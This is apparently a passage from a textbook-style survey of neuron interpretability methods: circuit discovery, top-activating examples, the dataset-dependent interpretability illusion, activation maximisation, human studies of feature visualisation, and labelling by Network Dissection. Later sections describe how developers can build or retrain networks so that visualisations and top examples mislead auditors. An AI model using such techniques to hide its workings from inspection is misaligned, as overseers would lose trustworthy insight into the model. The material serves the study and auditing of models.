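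This differs sharply from earlier results. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while about 100 autoencoder features explained most of it. The results come from different models and possibly different units, since Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used the MLP output instead of neuron activations. The autoencoder circuits also had an advantage because they could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit. Neurons have no such error because they are part of the original model.

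The main findings also held in two Gemma-2 models. In Llama, the findings held when the researchers scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of a paired sentence, and when they tested the circuits with zero ablation. The small circuits are therefore unlikely to depend on one model or one choice of baseline.

Most of the neurons identified made sense for the task. For openings like the one about the secretaries, the highest-scoring neurons at the subject were in the middle layers and often responded to singular or plural nouns. One had its strongest positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mainly in late layers and related to the verb's form.

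A circuit should also show which neurons affect which others. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, scored the connections between them and kept the strongest. Keeping about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of over 80%. That is a small fraction of the connections in the model, but still too many to read as a diagram.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper looks at the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas first. Researchers at Anthropic had already found such a step in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for it in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

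They scored every neuron with RelP against a baseline of zero, using the sum of the five highest logits as the output. They kept only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum, and removed 12 more by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. An always-active neuron can score highly against zero whatever the question is. The choice of baseline caused the same problem for "The parents".

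This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 of them using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if those neurons supply the state and others turn a state into its capital.

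The most convincing result involves a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value across 50 similar questions. In most cases, varying this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The range includes complete removal and stays fairly close to the neuron's natural behaviour, so the test gives better evidence of what the neuron does in these questions than a multiplier of −4 would.

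The evidence for the full six-part story is weaker. The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They also selected the steering strength separately for each group. The experiment shows that these neurons can control the steps in the story, but the other 234 may affect the decision in ways the story leaves out.

Attribution scores can also reveal a role that a neuron's description misses. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each neuron's scores on a grid, with one number along each axis. Some grids had clean diagonal stripes, meaning that the neuron mattered only when the sum ended in a particular digit. One neuron almost perfectly picked out sums ending in 7, although its description was about the format of years in texts on US presidents or historical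 timelines. As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked remainders after division by other numbers. They found almost none, apart from one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, both useful in base ten.

All of these tasks use sentences that are much more regular than ordinary text. Comparing matched sentences isolates a single difference, but also cancels out whatever the sentences share, such as the signal that a verb comes next. In mean ablation, the averages come from sentences built on the same pattern, so an ablated neuron can still pass on information common to all of them. The 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, but may not explain why it produces a verb at all.

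Ranking neurons by their average score over 300 pairs can also miss one that matters only in an unusual sentence. The Dallas circuit avoids this because it comes from a single prompt, but it has no matched question to show which neurons are specific to Dallas. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that such experiments are also limited because they rely on known pairs of inputs and one-token answers. A free-form answer has no single logit to explain and no obvious second input to patch from, so the user has to choose both before scoring any neurons.

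## Reading a neuron from the inputs that activate it

Attribution scores and ablation can identify the neurons behind a decision, but they don't show what those neurons respond to. To find out, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts or images and look at the inputs that activate each neuron most. The method is simple, and its answers are often convincing even when they are wrong.

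### Building the display

Gerstner and Schütze built their GLUScope pages from about 20 million tokens of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, which took about five days on one GPU. For each neuron, they saved counts, averages and the 16 strongest examples of each sign combination. Producing a page for one neuron from this saved data takes at most a minute.

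A text can appear only once in each list, even if many of its tokens activate the neuron. Otherwise, a single document that repeats a phrase could fill all 16 places. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating a neuron's multiple meanings, ranks positions within images instead, so several patches of one photograph can appear in the same list.

The examples are easier to read with the activations drawn on them. Token colouring shades each token by the neuron's activation there, which can show that the neuron fired on a less noticeable word than the reader would expect. OLMo's "again" neuron, for example, fires on "once". A model that writes from left to right can't use later words, so the cause of an activation must be in the coloured token or before it. The words that follow are only a clue to what the neuron was helping to predict. For images, a position map enlarges the channel's grid of activations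 and lays it over the photograph. It is as coarse as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer.

A histogram shows how often each level of activation occurs. If a neuron has zero activation on 99% of tokens, an ordinary histogram shows one tall bar at zero and almost nothing else, so the counts need a logarithmic scale. For a gated neuron, the histogram also needs to show both positive and negative activations.

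Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts displays like these. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It later concentrated on other units, such as sparse autoencoder features, but in November 2026 it announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. A dashboard lists a unit's top activations, the output tokens whose logits it raises and lowers most, and its activation density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. The dashboard for one autoencoder feature in Qwen3-32B gives a density of 0.013%. The corpus was 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 270 tokens.

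Users can also quickly check a guess by typing in their own text and seeing how the unit responds. If every top example is a question about a bridge, they can try a statement about a bridge and a question about something else.

### What the strongest examples leave out

A neuron can fire on most chess-related tokens and only a small share of other tokens, yet most of its firings can still be unrelated to chess. Suppose that 1 token in 1,000 is related to chess, and that a neuron fires on 80% of those tokens and on 0.5% of all others. In a million tokens, it fires on 800 of the 1,000 chess tokens and on 4,995 of the 999,000 others, so only 14% of its 5,795 firings are on chess tokens.

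The top examples may still all be about chess if chess activates the neuron most strongly. The table groups the same firings by strength.

| Activation | Chess tokens | Other tokens | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 0 to 2 | 400 | 4,895 | 8% |
| All firings | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |

The top 16 inputs all come from the first row. Sampling ten firings from each of the three bands would show the neuron's other uses, but the user would then have to weight the bands by size, because the plain average of the three percentages is 62%, more than four times the true figure. Testing whether the weak firings affect the model's output requires ablation.

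A list of the neuron's firings leaves out the 200 chess tokens on which it stayed silent. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that ask people to compare a neuron's description only with its top inputs, because this misses both the weaker activations and the matching inputs that fail to activate the neuron. It instead measures the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. That correlation is only 0.33 for the chess neuron, if a firing counts as 1 and silence as 0.

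The strongest examples also miss the interpretable part of the "again" neuron's range. Its activations run from −5.12 to 3.48, but those related to "again" never exceed 1.58. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model whose apparent meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In images generated to produce low activation, the main evidence was green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while at high activation it was the ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably call the feature a ball detector.

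Some tools therefore sample more widely. Gerstner and Schütze's survey mentions OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which shows examples from several activation ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. MaxAct*, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison, saves the 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them. Those 1,000 would include about the strongest sixth of the chess neuron's firings and all of the Qwen feature's.

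The number of examples to read depends on their purpose. *Circuit Insights* cites earlier work suggesting that using more than 5 to 10 top examples adds little to an automatically written description. Checking whether a neuron responds to a single feature can take more. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether each neuron's top images shared one coherent feature. Fewer neurons passed as the model was given more images, and the share that passed began to settle at about 20 images. If a fifth of a neuron's strong activations have a second meaning, five random examples from those activations will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and 20 examples will miss it about 1% of the time.

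### When the meaning changes with the dataset

Even a clear pattern in the top examples can disappear when the corpus changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Their main example is unit 221 in the last layer. On Quora, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events on a particular date. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

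To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators ten sentences at a time, without revealing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

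A unit's top sentences usually shared a pattern, but the pattern depended on the dataset. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

One cause of the illusion is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's vector for it. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along a direction often resemble each other, whether or not the direction itself has a meaning. A few odd sentences also appeared in the top results for many units. For example, one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the Quora top ten for 56 of the 768 units. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

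Bolukbasi and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested the full range of activations. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but almost none would be expected by chance. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

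The units in this study are coordinates of the vector that BERT produces at a marker before each sentence, not hidden units of an MLP block. We have less reason to expect these coordinates to be interpretable, so it isn't very surprising that random directions did just as well. The warning about datasets still applies to neurons, because their top examples also come from a corpus the researcher chose.

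*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied MLP neurons that promote one particular next token, using their top examples from the Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's examples came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a dataset-specific meaning less likely. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

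Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how much a neuron's apparent response to a Python construct, such as a for loop, depends on the surrounding code in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Wilam generated prompts containing the construct and varied the surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public files. Each neuron's score was its average activation on these prompts minus its average on prompts where the same word had another role, for instance in a comment. Wilam measured noise by redrawing the surrounding code at the same rates. Changing the rates moved the scores by a median of 2.34 times that noise, so the scores depended on the surrounding code even when the construct stayed the same.

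Readers can also make the opposite mistake and miss what a strange set of examples has in common. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a case from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and so did the translated Bengali.

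### The sentiment neuron

A histogram of a single unit's activations can make that unit look like a complete explanation. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. The network was recurrent, an older design that reads text in order and keeps updating a fixed set of memory units, in this case 4,096. The training data had no sentiment labels. When the researchers fitted linear classifiers to the units' final values, they found that one unit closely tracked sentiment.

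A histogram of this unit's value at the end of each IMDB film review had two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews made them positive or negative, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

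These results show that the unit predicts a review's sentiment well and influences the text the network generates. Radford and colleagues also inferred that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but this doesn't follow. If other units carry the same information, adding them to the classifier would improve it just as little.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by removing the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, it rose slightly, and classifiers given 100 random units usually beat one given the sentiment unit alone. The other units therefore carried plenty of information about sentiment. The experiment left the language model unchanged, so it doesn't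 show whether the model relied on the unit.

The histogram also doesn't show what the unit does outside reviews. The IMDB dataset contains only reviews, half positive and half negative, so there was no large body of unrelated text to hide the two humps, as there was for the chess neuron. Even on reviews, the unit's final value may depend too much on the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford set, the accuracy of a classifier using the final values of all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier using the units' average values over the whole sentence stayed at about 89%.

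Later language models also represent sentiment in a simple form, but not necessarily in one unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* finds that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment information across a range of models, and shows through interventions that this direction affects their output.

### Choices that change the reading

The corpus limits what a display can show. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron in the image model CLIP that responds to spiders, to pictures of the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man. A corpus of wildlife photographs would have made it look like a plain spider detector. One Neuronpedia label for a unit in Qwen3-4B records only that the unit never activated in the samples, possibly because they lacked the right text. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia's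 *fall update* offers separate top examples from chat and from other text. Someone explaining one decision should use at least two corpora, including one that resembles the input.

The threshold determines which activations count as firings. If only activations above 2 count, the share of the chess neuron's firings that are about chess rises from 14% to 80%, but the neuron misses 600 of the 1,000 chess tokens instead of 200. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares each activation with the neuron's median, since an activation of 6 is more unusual when the median is 0.2 than when it is 3. In its tests on ResNet-50, moving the threshold between 4 and 12 barely changed how well the interpretations scored, because the most informative examples were always above the threshold. The threshold matters much more for claims about how often a neuron responds to a concept.

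Short prompts can hide a neuron's dependence on distant text. Neuronpedia computed one dashboard for Qwen3-4B from prompts of 128 tokens, although the listed context size is 8,192. Prompts this short could not show that a neuron responds when a character returns after several pages. According to Neuronpedia, one of its labelling methods uses only the 24 tokens around the strongest activation, which is enough to recognise a phrase but perhaps not the topic of a document.

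Normalisation mainly affects comparisons between neurons, because dividing all of one neuron's activations by the same positive number leaves its examples in the same order. Many displays rescale each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10, which hides differences in strength between neurons, as it does between heat maps. Wilam instead measures each activation against the neuron's usual behaviour:

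z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the activation, and μ and σ are the neuron's mean and spread on ordinary code. A rise of 0.5 is 5σ for a neuron with σ = 0.1, but only 0.05σ for one with σ = 10. A neuron's usual activation also depends on the position in the prompt, so the Python function name "len" on the first line needs different values of μ and σ from the same name twenty lines later. Using coarser averages changed which neurons appeared to respond to a construct.

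## Generating inputs that activate a neuron

Activation maximisation builds an input from scratch and changes it step by step until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. Unlike a search for the strongest examples in a corpus, it is not limited to what somebody has already photographed or written. For images, the method is usually called feature visualisation. In experiments, the resulting pictures have helped people predict a neuron's behaviour no better than ordinary photographs, and often less well.

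### Following the gradient

Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets it out, the goal is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and the network's weights stay fixed. The search starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

with a small step size η. A gradient heat map displays this gradient once. Activation maximisation adds it to the image, computes a new one and carries on, often for thousands of steps.

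In the alarm network, the neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has an activation of 0.2 and a gradient of (1, 1) at the input (0.8, 0.4). A step of 0.1 therefore leads to (0.9, 0.5), where the activation is 0.4. If the readings cannot exceed 1, the search ends at (1, 1). A search that starts at (0.3, 0.4) never moves because the gradient there is zero. In a real network, the search generally finds only a local maximum, so the resulting image can depend on the starting noise.

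The target can also be a whole channel or a class. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better pictures of classes by maximising a class's logit than its probability, perhaps because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without further constraints, the search produces an image that activates the neuron strongly but is full of fine, meaningless patterns. This can happen because small changes to many pixel values add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of these values, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the sum by about 15, although no single change is visible.

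Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why the patterns are so fine. They think it is partly because many networks skip positions or pool neighbouring ones between layers, which puts a chequerboard pattern into the gradient. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. The patterns do excite the neuron, but photographs don't contain them, so they do little to explain a decision about a photograph.

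### How each remedy changes the picture

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) is the penalty, or regulariser, and λ sets its strength. Total variation, a common choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, while a single edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, scores 1. The penalty therefore suppresses noise but also discourages real edges, so the picture comes out smooth even if the neuron responds to fine texture. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect.

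Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. Only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes keep growing. This removes a lot of noise, but it also tends to suppress any pattern that the neuron detects only at one exact angle or size.

The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, such as a second network trained to generate photographs. This restricts the search to images the generator can produce. Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. For example, if a generator always produces dogs on grass, a neuron that responds to dogs' ears will appear to respond also to grass.

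Their own method combines random transformations with describing the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, rescaled so that fine detail doesn't dominate the search. It also separates colours that usually vary together. Each picture took 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, then a second shift of up to 8, and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The researchers couldn't tell whether describing the image as waves only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures.

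Even a clean picture may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. One channel's picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures together, with a bonus for making them differ. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly fitted this guess, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, the bonus can add unrelated details just to make the pictures different.

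### Fixing the amount of detail

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 recipe fails on modern networks such as vision transformers, because too much fine detail still gets into the picture. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average in natural photographs and changes only the phases:

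φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ)))) ]

In this formula, r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves into an image. E is an average over random changes τ, which crop the image and add noise.

The pictures look more natural, but the constraint rules out some images. Plain grey contains no waves and regular stripes contain only a few, so MACO can't produce either, even if one would activate the neuron most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image unlike natural ones. They also found a trade-off between realism and activation. For one vision transformer, removing the random crops and noise raised the target logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less natural.

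*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the model, and proposes EnergyDPS as an alternative. A practical precaution is to generate the image with two different regularisers and be suspicious of anything that appears with only one.

Both old and new recipes are still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to the summed activations of the neurons that contributed to one prediction, producing a single image for the whole group. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation and random transformations to visualise sparse autoencoder features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the transformations from the 2017 recipe to visualise directions that represent concepts, because the plain search still tends to produce fine-grained artefacts.

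### Why text is harder

Tokens can't be changed in small steps, so the search can work on their vectors instead, as gradient scores for text do. But the resulting vectors generally match no real tokens, and replacing them with the nearest ones can lose much of the activation. *ContextBench* (2025) describes early attempts to overcome this problem as partially successful on smaller language models.

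Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then run the model on the actual text. They maximise

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

where t is the prompt and H(t) is its average cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising a language model finds each token given the ones before it. Suppose a readable prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 5, while a string of gibberish has 10 and 9. With λ = 1 the scores are 3 and 1, so the readable prompt wins. With λ = 0.1 they are 7.5 and 9.1, and the gibberish wins.

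The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the algorithm keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ. In each round it makes 32 variants of every prompt by replacing one token with a candidate chosen using the gradient, then keeps the best variant for each λ. A run of 300 rounds tries 76,800 variants. This is practical for a few neurons, but for thousands it takes less compute to scan a corpus once and save the top examples for all of them.

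One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. A corpus might contain few or no such cases. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting prompts, so a single run can easily miss what the neuron responds to. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations of up to 5, so the "example" label describes only the neuron's strongest activations.

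### What people learn from the pictures

Olah and colleagues argued that generated images can separate the features that cause a neuron to activate from those that only accompany them. For example, photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, while a generated image can show the eyes alone. If generated images help people understand a neuron, those people should be able to predict its response to a new photograph.

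*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either generated by the 2017 recipe or chosen from a dataset of photographs, then picked which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) set a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different square covered, and picked the copy that activated the channel more. In both tasks, guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

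| Task and reference images | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the photograph, nine strongest and nine weakest (10 participants) | 82% | 92% |
| Same task and display, second experiment (23 participants) | 72% | 91% |
| Same task, only one strong image | 65% | 73% |
| Pick the covered copy, nine strongest | 67% | 66–67% |

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people knew the answer in 64% of trials and guessed in the rest, their expected accuracy would be 82%. If they knew it in 84%, it would be 92%. Participants in the first experiment were also several seconds faster with photographs. In the second, people with experience of such networks did no better than others.

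The first task gave photographs an advantage, because the images to be judged were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how the network handles natural images. That is a good answer when explaining a decision about a photograph, but less so when looking for unusual inputs that might trigger a neuron.

The test with covered squares checked the claim about causes more directly. In it, generated images were as good as photographs, but neither helped much. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, and choosing the copy whose main object was more visible scored 63%. Mixing the two kinds of reference image didn't help either.

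*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy was about 80% with photographs and lower with generated images for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't make units easier to understand. In two networks, the researchers also replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy then fell close to chance with generated images and dropped sharply with photographs. With both kinds of reference image, people therefore seem to learn more about a unit's extremes than about its usual behaviour.

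Photographs are the better starting point when a suitable collection exists. Generated images can then suggest which part of the photographs matters, and editing that part can test this. MACO may bring generated images closer to photographs in usefulness. In an experiment with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues found that MACO images helped people predict the effect of covering part of an image, while images from the 2017 method were not significantly better than no images. The experiment didn't include photographs as reference images, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are as helpful as photographs.

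### Pictures that hide what a neuron does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they handle photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. The rest of the circuit amounts to

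B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant, such as 100. If a photograph gives F = 5 and D = 3, then B is 0, C is 5 and A is 5, so A copies the feather unit. If a generated image gives the same values, B is 3, C is 0 and A copies the doughnut unit. The search for an image that activates A therefore draws a doughnut. The trick works because a generated image is easy to tell from a photograph at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture.

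Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then tried a method that needs no classifier. Generated images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so the team added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until activations reach that higher level. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change.

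"Don't Trust Your Eyes" tests whether an ordinary network, InceptionV1, processes generated images of a class in the same way as photographs of that class. It measures the similarity of their activations at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A generated image of a cat can therefore activate the cat unit without going through most of the processing steps that a photograph of a cat does. The test covered only output units and the 2017 generation method, but it is a useful check for newer methods.

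Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect search can't guarantee that a user understands a neuron well enough to predict its activation on another input. They assume that the user knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other way of using this information has a better worst-case guarantee, and the user can't even reliably tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

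If the readings in the alarm network vary from 0 to 1 and h1 is halved, both neurons have a maximum of 1. Each has its lowest value at (0, 0) and its highest at (1, 1), so their visualisations can be identical. At (0.7, 0.7), however, the halved h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.4, so h1 is closer to its maximum and h2 is closer to its minimum.

This result concerns the worst case, and participants in the experiments did better than chance, so the pictures contain some information about real units. The same limit applies to anyone who looks only at the photographs that activate a unit most and least strongly, but a corpus also contains photographs with activations in between.

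### Detecting a manipulated neuron

An auditor who inspects the architecture can find an added circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that a developer can avoid this detection by changing only the existing weights. The developer retrains the network so that, near the usual starting noise and along a path from there to a chosen image, the neuron's gradient points towards that image. The gradient's length is γ times the remaining distance, so each step of size η multiplies the distance by (1 − ηγ). If ηγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second training goal keeps the activations on real images close to their original values.

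The proof covers plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked against searches with random transformations. In small networks, the result was an almost perfect copy of the chosen image. In a ResNet-50, the result reproduced a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not the layout of the original picture.

Bareeva and colleagues also report a simple defence that recovers what the neuron responds to. The attack depends on knowing where the search will start, so another sensible check is to start it somewhere unusual. However, a developer who expects this could prepare for more starting points. Switching to photographs doesn't remove the risk either. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) manipulated models so that a neuron's top examples from a dataset were misleading.

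### Activation atlases

Neurons rarely act alone, so visualising them one at a time can miss what a network does with a combination of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to whole layers of InceptionV1. An activation atlas is a large map of small generated images, each representing a common combination of activations.

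To build an activation atlas, researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a vector of every channel's activation in one layer, at one random position per photograph. A standard algorithm placed these vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image that would produce roughly that average. They also multiplied activations by gradients, as in the attribution scores for single neurons, to estimate which classes each cell supports.

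An atlas can also compare two classes. Carter and colleagues arranged the cells for "frying pan" and "wok" by how much more they supported one class than the other. The wok side included something that looked like noodles. The researchers pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to see whether the model's answer would change, then repeated the test on many more photographs. According to OpenAI, which worked on the project with Google, noodles in the corner of the image fooled the model 45% of the time. The training photographs probably showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

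In another comparison, between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba diver side contained a shiny, round metallic shape that the network associated with steam locomotives. Carter told The Verge that the puzzled team tried adding a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeller, which changed the network's answer to "scuba diver". The network was apparently using the same activations for locomotives and air tanks. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", possibly because the ball's red stitching resembles the shark's teeth and mouth.

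Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 cases, or 1 in 2 when placed in the best corner at the best size. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the original object. These tests are much stronger evidence than the atlas, because they change the input and measure the effect on the output. The atlas was still useful for finding patches that nobody had thought to test.

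Not every comparison produced a patch that worked, and the researchers tried only one network. An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide important ones if the grid is too coarse. The layout depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm, so similar features can end up in different places in two atlases, which makes it hard to compare two layers or two versions of a network.

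## Describing neurons in words and scoring the descriptions

Writing descriptions by hand is slow. An expert working with Choi and colleagues needed about 3.6 minutes for each of 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that rate, describing one pole of all 458,752 neurons would take more than 27,000 hours. Researchers have therefore automated both the writing and the scoring, which measures how well a description matches the neuron's activations. Scoring is at least as hard as writing, because several standard scores can be high even when the description is wrong.

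### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave each channel of an image network a label from a fixed list. The list came from Broden, a dataset they assembled from images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
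2. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the positions above the threshold. These positions form the mask M.
3. Compare the mask with the area L that carries a given label, adding up over all images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area inside both the mask and the label divided by the area inside at least one of them. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

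This cut-off is less lenient than it looks because the mask covers only 0.5% of positions. If a label covers 5% of the pixels and the whole mask falls inside it, the IoU is only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. A channel here passes the cut-off once about 42% of its mask falls inside the label, so most of its strongest activations may be somewhere else.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label described most of the image regions that activated a channel most strongly. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, people agreed with the labels for 71% of the interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden had few suitable labels. For descriptions written by people, agreement was 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. The method also gave some support for studying single channels. When the researchers randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional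 layer, the number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contained the same information.

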